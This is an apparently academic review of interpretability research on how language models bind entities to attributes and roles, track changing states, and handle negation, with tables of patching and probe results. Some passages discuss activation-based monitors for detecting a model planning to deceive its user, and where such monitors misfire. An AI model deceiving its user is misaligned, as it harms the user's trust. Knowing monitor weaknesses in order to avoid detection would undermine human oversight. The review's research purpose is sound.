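In the paper's main test, pretraining adds 12 to 19 points. In the stricter control, the gain falls to about 3 or 4 points in the two larger models and disappears in the two smaller ones. Griffiths and Musolesi reply that a single trainable token may be too narrow a channel for the smallest models, and that probes on individual layers still found some role information in those models before any training on the task. Even so, most of the gain in the main test seems to depend on retraining the word vectors. Results from the stricter control also suggest that role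 information grows with scale, at least within this range of very small models.

The objection to natural text also applies to Griffiths and Musolesi's study. They point out that a word's input vector is the same in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", so any information about its role must come from the transformer. But they didn't test the models on reversed pairs like these. Someone who knew only which words were in the sentence could often answer "Who took a walk?", and questions about where or when are even easier. The scores therefore reflect both knowledge of roles and knowledge of which answers are plausible.

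### Are roles localised?

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for neurons that respond to a particular role, set their weights to zero before fine-tuning, and measured the model's score on questions about that role. Removing the "agent" neurons lowered the score on agents by 2.9 points in the smallest model and raised it by 14.4 in the largest. The researchers infer that role information becomes more distributed as models grow, and that the agent neurons in larger models interfere with performance.

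These numbers are fragile because each comes from one training run and the baselines were very low. The smallest model fell from 2.9 to zero, and the largest rose from 9.6 to 24. The researchers also selected at most 20 neurons per layer, out of 512 in the smallest model and 3,072 in the largest, so they removed a smaller share of the bigger models. Their repeats on existing models, without retraining, are more convincing. Removing agent neurons lowered the score by 9.4 points in GPT-2 Small but only 0.8 in GPT-2 Medium. In Pythia, a family of open models, it lowered the score by 8.3 points in the 70-million-parameter version but had no measurable effect in the 410-million-parameter version. Removing random neurons had almost no effect.

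This supports the claim that a few neurons matter less in larger models, but whether larger models are "more distributed" is open to question. When the researchers switched off whole attention and MLP layers one at a time, 2.3 of the 4 layers in the smallest model accounted for 80% of the total effect on agents, compared with 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium. The number of layers rises, but the share of the model's layers falls from 58% to 44%.

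Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, found much stronger localisation in models of up to a billion parameters. They compared prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which calls for a destination, and "The courier delivered the package with the", which calls for an instrument. For the roles they report in most detail, 20 attention heads and MLPs accounted for about 90% of the measured influence on the answer. However, they kept only the 200 strongest connections, which favours a compact result. They also didn't test agents and patients, and the prepositions indicate the roles they did test. The models could therefore have a small circuit that uses "to" and "with" as well as a more spread-out mechanism for working out who saved whom.

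### Larger models

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that roles are available in larger models. It tested three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, varying role and word order separately across actives, passives and several other constructions. A linear probe recovered the roles almost perfectly from the residual stream, even for noun pairs it hadn't been trained on. It did not do so from the J-space, the part of the activation that the Jacobian lens can translate into words.

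This result may not contradict the poor results for hidden units in BERT and Llama 2, because the tests differ in more than model size. Dawlah and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify the role of one participant, while Denning and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell if two sentences matched. Dawlah and colleagues also held out nouns, while Denning and colleagues held out constructions. A probe that learned a separate rule for each construction could pass a test like Dawlah and colleagues' and fail one like Denning and colleagues'.

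Two other studies offer some evidence on whether models use this information. In the three language models that Zhang and McCoy studied, linear probes could identify the subject and object, but the probes were applied only to active sentences. The patching experiments did cross from active to passive, since the models had to complete "the student will be seen by the" after "the linguist will see the student". However, the linguist is the only other person mentioned, so a model could answer by elimination without representing who saw whom.

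In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) edited the binding between words and their positions. In their example, they change a network's activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" moves from the subject's adjective to the object's. The network then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A bag of concepts can't explain this, because both sentences contain the same words. However, the positions in that example are grammatical, and a model could track subjects and objects without having a common code for agents across actives and passives.

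The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Denning and colleagues mainly measured which properties dominate a representation, and in their models grammar and shared words outweighed roles. Probes measure whether role information is available at all, and in the larger models it is. This difference matters when choosing a monitoring method. Dawlah and colleagues point out that a model planning to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive the model. A monitor that flags any activation resembling a stored example of the first could easily flag the second, while a probe trained on roles might tell them apart.

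## Intervention studies of how attributes are tied to entities

Most intervention studies of binding use simpler sentences than "the doctor treated the nurse". Their texts give several people or objects one property each, as in "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Japan." The researchers make up the pairings, so the model can't have learned them in training. To answer where Greg lives, it needs activations that tie Greg to Italy.

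The standard account of how language models tie attributes to entities comes from *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). In its main task, the model reads a text such as "Greg lives in the capital city of Italy. Laura lives in the capital city of Japan" and is asked which city one of the people lives in. To answer "Rome" for Greg, the model has to find the right country and then recall its capital.

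### Binding IDs

The account has four steps:

1. The model gives each pair an abstract tag, called a binding ID, that doesn't depend on the name or the country. Greg's pair gets tag 0 and Laura's gets tag 1.
2. The activations at "Greg" encode Greg and tag 0, and those at "Laura" encode Laura and tag 1.
3. The activations at "Italy" encode Italy and tag 0, and those at "Japan" encode Japan and tag 1.
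4. To answer a question about Greg, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt write this with two binding functions. Γ_E(e, k) is the activation for entity e with tag k, and Γ_A(a, k) is the activation for attribute a with tag k. After reading the text, the model holds Γ_E(Greg, 0), Γ_A(Italy, 0), Γ_E(Laura, 1) and Γ_A(Japan, 1). They also claim that nothing else in these activations affects the answer. This is a strong claim, because a model could instead record Greg's name in the activations at "Italy", or match each name to the nearest country.

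Their first test, for what they call factorizability, replaces the activations at one word. Suppose a second text begins "Ana lives in the capital city of Peru". The researchers copy the activations at "Peru", from every layer, over those at "Italy" in the first text. They freeze the activations at all later words in that text, so the change can only affect how the model answers the question. If the activations at "Peru" recorded Ana's name, the model should no longer be able to answer where Greg lives. If they encode only Peru and tag 0, it should now answer that Greg lives in Lima.

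Meta's LLaMA-30b behaved as the binding-ID account predicts. When the researchers replaced one person's country, the model linked the new country to that person, and its answer about the other person stayed the same. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model gave the right city for the new name, but spread its probability almost evenly over the cities when asked about the old name.

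The second test is for position independence. LLaMA uses position information in each layer's attention calculation rather than adding it to the residual stream, so researchers can change an activation's apparent position without altering the activation. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names' activations past each other until they had swapped places. A model that matched names to nearby countries would then have put Greg in Tokyo, but the answers barely changed. Moving the countries had a slightly larger effect because the model favoured whichever country came later, no matter who the question was about. They treat this as a general bias and correct for it by subtracting the median score for the first or second city before comparing the two. The correction doesn't use the right answers, so it can't produce the binding by itself.

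### Switching the tags

These tests don't show what a tag looks like. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it is a vector which the model adds to the content:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the vector for the name or country, and b is the vector for the tag. Adding tags can work because each name and country has its own token position. A name and its country can have different tag vectors, as long as the model can match them.

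Researchers can't observe a tag vector alone, but they can estimate the difference between two of them. They take the average activation of the second country over many texts and subtract the average activation of the first:

Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Feng and Steinhardt used 500 texts with varying countries, so the countries' own vectors cancel out. The method can work only if the second pair gets roughly the same tag in every text, because tags chosen afresh for each text would cancel out too.

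Adding Δ_A to the activation at "Italy" gives

f_A(Italy) + b_A(0) + b_A(1) − b_A(0) = f_A(Italy) + b_A(1)

and subtracting it from the activation at "Japan" gives f_A(Japan) + b_A(0). Greg still has tag 0, which now belongs to Japan, so the model should answer "Tokyo". Swapping the names' tags instead should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original answer. The table shows these predictions for Greg and Laura beside the accuracies that the researchers measured over many such texts.

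| Tags swapped | Tags of Greg, Laura | Tags of Italy, Japan | Predicted city for Greg | Measured accuracy, first person | Measured accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Rome | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Tokyo | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Tokyo | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Rome | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy is the share of answers that agree with the original text. It compares only the two cities, so 0% means the model preferred the wrong city every time. The last row is the most convincing because the two swaps cancelled out. If the added vectors simply damaged the activations, adding more of them should have lowered accuracy further. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or above.

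In LLaMA-13b, the researchers also replaced the difference between the two pairs' tags with new vectors. Many mixtures of the original tag differences worked as tags, including some well outside the range of the originals. Accuracy fell to chance, about 50%, when the two pairs' new tags were close together, and recovered when they were far apart. The tags therefore seem to occupy a continuous subspace in which the model confuses nearby tags. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) later used such a subspace to decode whole propositions.

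### How far the tags generalise

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps worked better in the larger ones. To test whether binding IDs from one task work in another, they removed the IDs from texts about three people and their countries, which brought accuracy close to chance (33%), and then added differences between IDs measured on other tasks.

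| Task that supplied the tags | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| Capitals, one sentence per person | 88% |
| Capitals, all names listed before all countries | 87% |
| Foods that people like | 80% |
| Colours of shapes | 71% |
| Short biographies | 47% |
| None (random vectors) | 31% |

If the same tags can tie people to foods and to countries, they probably don't encode the relation itself. A matching tag would show that Greg and Italy belong together, but not whether Greg lives there, was born there or dislikes it. The model would have to store that information elsewhere.

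A harder task tested whether the model could reason with the altered pairing. The question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked for a named person's favourite colour. LLaMA-65b got 73% to 79% right. Swapping one set of tags reduced this to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both brought it back to 71% to 77%. The swaps also worked almost perfectly on texts that tied three things together, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts".

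The account failed in two cases. One was the biographies task, where the attribute is a whole description of someone's life, and replacing the activation at its first token didn't transfer it. This failure may only show that the test was too narrow for long attributes.

The other failure is more serious. In a multiple-choice task, the text listed a letter for "positive" and a letter for "negative" before showing a film review to classify. LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task, so the researchers used Tulu-13b, a model tuned to follow instructions. They prepared a second text with the letters swapped, and copied over activations from the end of an option's wording. The option and its place in the list were the same in both texts, so on the binding-ID account the model's answers should have stayed the same. Instead, they switched almost completely. The activations at the option must have recorded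 its letter directly, without a shared tag. A method that decodes pairings by matching tags would miss this kind of pairing.

Binding information can also be present when the model answers wrongly. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe could recover the right pairing from the hidden states in some failed trials. Pushing the activations towards the probe's answer raised average accuracy in all eight models given this intervention. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) cautions that estimating vectors as differences of means assumes an approximately linear code and may understate binding information that a model stores in some other way.

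### Tags and order of mention

Greg's pair has tag 0 because it comes first, so a tag could be just a rank. The position test shows that the model doesn't rely on where a word's activation appears to be, but the activation itself could still encode "first" or "second".

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for such a rank. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes. In one text, Box Z holds the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map, in that order. They asked the model what one box contained and recorded the activation at that box's letter in the question. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to these activations. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, a single direction arranged the boxes by order of mention.

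Steering along this direction moved the answer down the list. Dai and colleagues asked about Box Z, which contains the coffee, and shifted the activation at "Z" in equal steps. One step changed the answer to "stone" and two changed it to "map". But the third step still gave "map", and the fourth skipped "coat" and gave "string". They suggest that each rank covers a range of values, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. Over many texts, three steps most often produced the fourth object, as expected.

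They then checked that the direction encodes a box's rank and not the number of tokens before it. Opening the text with filler such as "I will find out that" moves every box later without changing their order. A box's value along the direction correlated strongly with its rank and almost not at all with filler length. Steering still worked when a long run of "ah, ah" separated the first pair from the second.

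The most revealing control removed the relation between objects and boxes. The new texts mention objects and boxes in the same order without linking them, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The ordering values of the objects and boxes still correlated almost as strongly. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and carries little information about whether two things are related. A monitor that paired things by this direction alone could therefore wrongly report that the apple is in Box E.

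The same steering changed answers in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code. The effect was about twice as large in Float-7B as in Llama2-7B, and the researchers suggest that training on code strengthened the mechanism. But they multiplied the steering by 5 in Float-7B and by 3 in Llama2-7B, which could explain some of the difference.

Dai and colleagues altered activations only in the question, while Feng and Steinhardt altered them only in the text. Together, the two studies support tag matching, but neither explains how a model assigns the tags as it reads. Rank may also be only part of the mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) notes that the original study used two or three pairs, and that accounts based on position alone predict models' answers poorly with seven pairs. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that models that process images also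 use position-based indices to bind an object's features.

### Training conditions that produce binding IDs

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when binding IDs develop. Each prompt had two pairs followed by a query, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The actual prompts used arbitrary tokens in place of these words, and the pairings changed from prompt to prompt.

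Their intervention changes the activation at the last word. They averaged this activation separately over prompts that ask about the first pair and prompts that ask about the second. To switch a question from the first pair to the second, they subtracted the first average and added the second. They estimated the averages with half of the entity words and tested them on the other half, so a successful switch can't depend on the particular words. The flip rate, which is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the other pair's attribute, reached 100% with varied training data.

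Li and Webb also traced which attention heads carry the tag. "Greg Italy Laura Japan Greg" and "Laura Japan Greg Italy Greg" both have the answer "Italy", but Greg's pair comes first in the first prompt and second in the second. If a head carries the pair's rank, copying its output from the first prompt into the second should push the answer towards "Japan", which is in the second prompt's first pair. They found this effect mainly in two heads in the first layer, so the tag in these networks is also a rank. Heads in later layers then retrieved the attribute.

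Two features of the training data affected the flip rate:

- **Vocabulary size.** With only five words the flip rate was 23%, and with larger vocabularies it was close to 100%. Five words allow at most 800 different prompts, few enough for a network to memorise.
- **Fixed roles.** When any word could be an entity or an attribute, the flip rate was 100%. When every word had only one of these roles, it fell to 44%.

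The second result is a little surprising because ordinary language is closer to the condition with fixed roles. "Greg" nearly always names a person and "Italy" a place, yet LLaMA has binding IDs for both. Perhaps the size and variety of its training data make up for these fixed roles.

In a companion task, the networks had to continue an ABA or ABB pattern. With 100 words and these two rules, they answered at least 95% of prompts correctly, but a similar intervention flipped only 5% of answers. With ten rules, it flipped 95%. Further training on the two rules, long after accuracy had levelled off, also raised the flip rate sharply. Equally accurate networks can therefore use different mechanisms, and a network's mechanism can change during training with little effect on its accuracy.

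Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture, since even a network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% on the binding task. But their intervention is a weaker test of binding IDs than the swaps in LLaMA, because it shows that the network has a general code for "the question is about the second pair", but not that each attribute carries a matching tag. In the network without attention, all the words share one long vector, and the edit might simply make the network output the fourth word.

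### From attributes to roles

These experiments all test attribute binding, which only requires knowing which things belong together. If "Greg" and "Italy" have the same tag, it is clear which is the person and which is the country. But in "The doctor treated the nurse", both nouns are people and both belong to the same event. A shared tag would group "doctor", "treated" and "nurse", and could keep them apart from another event in the same text, but it wouldn't show who treated whom. Rank wouldn't either, because a passive sentence reverses the order of the nouns but keeps their roles.

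Models may encode an object's role separately from its location. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, studied questions such as "Is the circle to the left or right of the square?" in three models that accept images and text. Swapping the two objects in the question reverses the answer, although neither object has moved. The researchers found vectors, similar to binding IDs, that encode the objects' locations, and a separate direction that encodes which object the question asks about and which is the reference point. Disrupting this direction made answers that depend on the roles less accurate, and steering along it improved accuracy on photographs in most tests.

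Agent and patient roles may be harder to isolate. Binding vectors work for new names and even new tasks, but the role probes that Dawlah and colleagues trained were nearly perfect only on noun pairs from their training data. On a new pair, probes that read the noun's full activation scored between 59% and 64%, where chance is 50%. Pushing activations along a fitted role direction changed the roles no more than control pushes did, although another check suggested that the edits may have been too weak to reveal an effect.

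## Intervention studies with many entities, relations and changes

A text about two people with one fact each is an easy test for a system of tags. A real document may mention dozens of people, give several facts about each, and then change some of them. Models recall pairs of names and facts less accurately as the number of pairs grows. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters lists that assigned a task to each name. They looked for the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway from a model's score on a single pair to chance. The median was 3 pairs for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones.

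### Three ways to find an answer

If a binding ID is roughly a rank, longer lists should be harder because the model has more ranks to tell apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (October 2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested this with lists of up to 20 groups of items. They ran ten tasks on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though only two models did all ten. They found that models retrieve answers in three ways, which one of their example texts illustrates: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea."

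- **Positional retrieval.** To answer what Tim loves, the model works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and takes the food or drink from the fourth pair. This is the binding-ID account, with ranks as tags.
- **Lexical retrieval.** The model looks for the item whose activation records the name "Tim".
- **Reflexive retrieval.** To answer who loves tea, the model can't look for a name whose activation records "tea", because "Tim" comes first and the model reads from left to right. Instead, the activation at "tea" holds a pointer to "Tim", which the model picks up and follows.

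In ordinary text, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers wrote a second text with different pairings: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea." They asked what Tim loves in the first text and what Ann loves in the second. They then copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

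| What the copied activation contributes | Answer about the first text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | Jam |
| Word: "Ann" | Ale |
| Pointer: to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing | Tea |

The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied activation already held the finished answer. To check, the researchers changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, which the first text doesn't mention. The model then didn't answer "cod", as if it had a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the activation from one layer later, the model did answer "cod".

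With 20 groups, position determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, so the model seemed to represent the position only roughly. The likely reason is that the middle groups had similar activations. Linear probes could easily identify the first and last groups, but the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists. In the middle, the models relied more on the other two methods, mainly using pointers when the answer was the first item in its group and words when it was the last.

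### How well the combined model works

The researchers combined the three methods in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the position, word and pointer select. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. They fitted the widths and weights to how Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, behaved after patches like those above. The table shows how closely the formula's probabilities matched the model's on held-out combinations of p, l and r, where 1 is a perfect match.

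| Version of the formula | Answer is first in its group | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without words | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without pointers | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

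Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the gap between the full formula, which scores 0.95, and exact position alone, which scores 0.44 and does worse than treating all groups alike. Much of that gap comes from requiring position to be exact. A blurred position alone scores much higher, though still clearly below the full formula. The scores also compare averages over 150 patches for each combination, so they don't show that the formula can predict individual answers.

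The mix of methods depends on the model's architecture. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Most earlier work used models that apply it in every layer, but some newer models vary it between layers or leave it out of some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models. Of the answers that fitted any of the three methods, position accounted for the largest share in all 13 standard RoPE models, while words or pointers accounted for the largest share in all nine newer designs. Position's share ranged from 22% in Gemma-4 2B to 65% in Qwen2.5 72B.

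These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models trained the same way. Removing RoPE from the layers that attend to the whole text reduced the share of positional answers from 19% to 10%. A monitor that matches order tags may therefore work less well on newer architectures.

### What the position counts

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, asked whether models count names or facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. In Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the activation after a question about someone like Carol was closer to the average activation for her fact's position (second) than for her name's position (third) in at least 96% of cases.

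Zhou then measured the average change in this activation when the question moves from one fact to another, and added that change to the activation for questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen gave the answer from the intended fact 84% of the time, Gemma 54% and Llama 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. The added vector seems to specify which fact to use, with the answer itself coming from the new text.

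A question about a fact like "Alice loves Bob" may ask for the person who loves or the person loved, so the position of the fact isn't enough to determine the answer. Zhou found that the activations after such questions depend on both the fact and the slot being asked about. This is closer to role binding than anything in the Greg and Italy experiments, but the slots could still be grammatical subject and object rather than semantic roles.

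### A grid of entities and relations

Real texts also give each person several properties, which a single shared tag can't distinguish. An example is "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin."

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) propose that the model gives each attribute two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. Jose is the second person and residence is the second relation, so Berlin is in cell (2, 2) and Austin is in cell (2, 1). They looked for these indices in layer 15 of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using a regression method that finds the directions in which activations vary most closely with the indices. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices well. The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted along the top two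 directions.

To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers moved an attribute's activation h towards a chosen point p on it:

h(new) = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh)

W is the matrix that projects an activation onto the grid, and α sets the size of the step. The questions were posed by example, as in "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", because a model could answer a direct question by finding matching words in the text. The score for "Berlin" was highest when its activation was in Berlin's cell, and it fell as the activation moved away. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

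The researchers also changed the question instead of the text. The example "Sean to Perm" supplies the relation index, and "Jose" supplies the entity index. Shifting either index by one lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the attribute in the neighbouring cell.

The relation indices mostly followed the order in which the text had introduced the relations, even when later sentences mentioned them in a different order, so the index is more than a count of the words or attributes so far. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar positions on the grid. This makes the code more informative but could also make similar relations harder to tell apart.

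Dai and colleagues suggest using the grid for monitoring. In a test with sentences about people's jobs, homes and sex, it identified the right person for an attribute about 95% of the time, whether or not the pairing fitted a stereotype. But a cell number doesn't name the relation, so a monitor would also have to work out, for example, that the second relation is residence. A projection learned on one topic also often worked poorly on another until the researchers shifted the activations. They calculated a separate shift for each cell, which requires knowing the cell in advance.

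### When the facts change

When a text says where several objects are and then moves them around, a model could update its record after every move, or it could keep the original locations and the moves and combine them only when it has to answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities with texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain and then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

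The researchers trained linear probes on the activation at the final "the". If the model keeps a running record of the whole scene, a *global* probe should find which box each object is in. If it gathers only what the question requires, a *local* probe should find whether an object is in Box 1, but the global probe should fail. In CodeLlama-13B, global probes were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text (chance is about 12%), while local probes were right almost 90% of the time (chance is about 50%). Llama-3.1-70B, which is much better at the task, showed the same pattern.

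The local result is weaker than it sounds, because most of the mentioned objects aren't in the box and a probe can score well by usually answering no. In CodeLlama, the local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they reported were there. Similar probes at the box numbers inside the instructions found 29% of the objects, and only 13% of those they reported were there. This contrast supports the view that the model gathers the contents after the question.

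Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model goes through the changes in order, layer by layer, once it has processed the question. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers. They weren't, so the researchers conclude that the model combines the changes in parallel. This differs from the Othello network, whose activations contained the current board. Perhaps a model has less need to keep a running record with ordinary text, because it can attend back to the objects' names.

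Patching experiments with a different kind of change led to a similar conclusion. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, a text puts a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, then swaps them. The models kept the original pairings. When asked what was in Box R, they used the swap to redirect the search to Box S's original tag and fetched "sock" from its first mention. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of these questions correctly, compared with 34% for 38 random heads.

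### Removal without a scope

Removing a jar from Box 2 is a kind of negation, since it makes "the jar is in Box 2" false. Tang and colleagues found that the models they studied handle removal crudely. A "remove" instruction adds a tag to the object's activation that makes the model less likely to name the object in any box. When the researchers erased the tag at "jar", CodeLlama named the jar again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no such effect, although a probe could read from that position which object had left which box.

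The original dataset couldn't reveal this flaw, because no object was ever in two boxes. The researchers therefore wrote three new tests in which suppressing the object everywhere gives the wrong answer.

| Test | Object wrongly missing, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly missing, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
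| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in a single layer corrected 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two tests, which is good evidence that the tag causes them. The tag isn't tied to the claim it should negate, so it behaves like the loose "not" in a bag of concepts.

### Traits of the current and previous character

All of these models can attend to the earlier words that state a fact, but the activations at later words may also contain copies of it. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied these copies using texts that describe eight characters in turn, each with one of 15 traits. They recorded activations from Qwen3-32B at the end of each sentence and trained a probe to identify the trait of every character described so far. The probe had several sets of weights, which they call slots, and learned which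 to use for each character at each position.

The probe identified 30% of the traits with one slot and 47% with two. One slot specialised in the character under discussion, and another in the previous character. The two slots' weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). So if Bob's description follows Alice's, the activations in Bob's description contain both characters' traits, but in different directions. A probe trained to find the current character's trait would miss Alice's trait there.

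The model uses the two slots differently. Bogdan and Lindsey took lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool" and patched the activations at one character's words. To make the model report that someone was tall, they had to change the activations at Alice's words. Changing the copy of Alice's information at Bob's words had almost no effect, and the same was true when they asked for the tall person's name. The copy did affect answers about who came after Alice, and steering it made the model more likely to report that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. The model therefore uses the copy for comparisons but not for direct questions about Alice.

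The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Bogdan and Lindsey found no separate slot for either speaker, even when the speakers described themselves. A monitor therefore can't assume that a fixed direction holds facts about the assistant.

Some sentences make it hard to rely on the current slot alone. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", the model has to connect "food" with two people and two actions. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about who prepares or consumes what, and larger open models often failed too. Most did almost perfectly when each action had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models from late 2025, were much more reliable on the combined sentences. They might store two pairings at one word or spread them over neighbouring words, but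 the test measured only their answers.

### Several mechanisms, and the limits of one position

Models seem to have several binding mechanisms. The grid and positional retrieval may be the same one, since both use the order in which a text introduces things. Retrieval by word or by pointer is different, because it can still select an item when position indicates a different one. But in most of these experiments, the models keep facts at the words that state them and retrieve them when a question requires it.

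This makes a single token position poor evidence of what a model represents. The last token before a question may lack most of the facts the model could use, and a token can also carry facts about the wrong entity. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave two objects different colours and tried to decode both colours from one object's token. Scores for that object's colour were only 0.07 higher than scores for the other object's colour in Qwen and 0.09 higher in Pythia, and the difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. A probe that found "red" at that token could easily assign it to the wrong object.

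Decoding from many positions together can create the opposite problem, because the decoder may compute the facts itself. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), a decoder that combined information from successive sentences recovered the state of simple stories with 98.1% accuracy from Qwen2.5-7B's activations. It reached 98.5% from the raw word vectors, before the model had processed them. Studies that decode from several positions therefore need a control that uses raw word vectors.

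## Behavioural and circuit studies of negation

A model that handles "not" properly has to register the word, connect it to the right claim and change its answer accordingly. In 2020, language models seemed to fail at the first step. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave them sentences with a blank, such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and found that they didn't distinguish the negated sentences from the affirmative ones.

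Later work showed that such models do represent the word "not". In *Probing Negation in Language Models*, Singh, Goel and colleagues trained linear probes on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, to detect whether a sentence contained "not". The probes were about 98% accurate even in the last layer, but their accuracy fell to chance when a random three-letter string replaced "not". Yet RoBERTa completes both "Germany is a member of" and "Germany is not a member of" with "NATO", and probes trained to distinguish true from false ordinary statements were mostly wrong about negated ones.

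Singh and colleagues suggest that the training text may partly explain why models handle negation poorly. "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America" can both appear in it, because they can be about different boys. The same word therefore often completes a sentence both with and without "not", which gives a model little evidence about when "not" should change the answer.

### Failure rates in current models

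Newer models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) adapted six existing benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images into 105,048 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The negated questions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

One study measured how often a model gave the same answer when a question was negated, using only questions the model had originally answered correctly. This restriction addresses an objection in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim) that earlier tests couldn't separate trouble with negation from not knowing the fact.

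| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated under negation | Changed answers that were of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 61% | 94% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 54% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 53% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 47% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 40% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37% | 98% |

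The averages for Llama and OLMo leave out the two image benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, commercial models that are not their makers' strongest, did no better than the best open model. When models did change their answer, they nearly always gave something of the same kind, such as another city.

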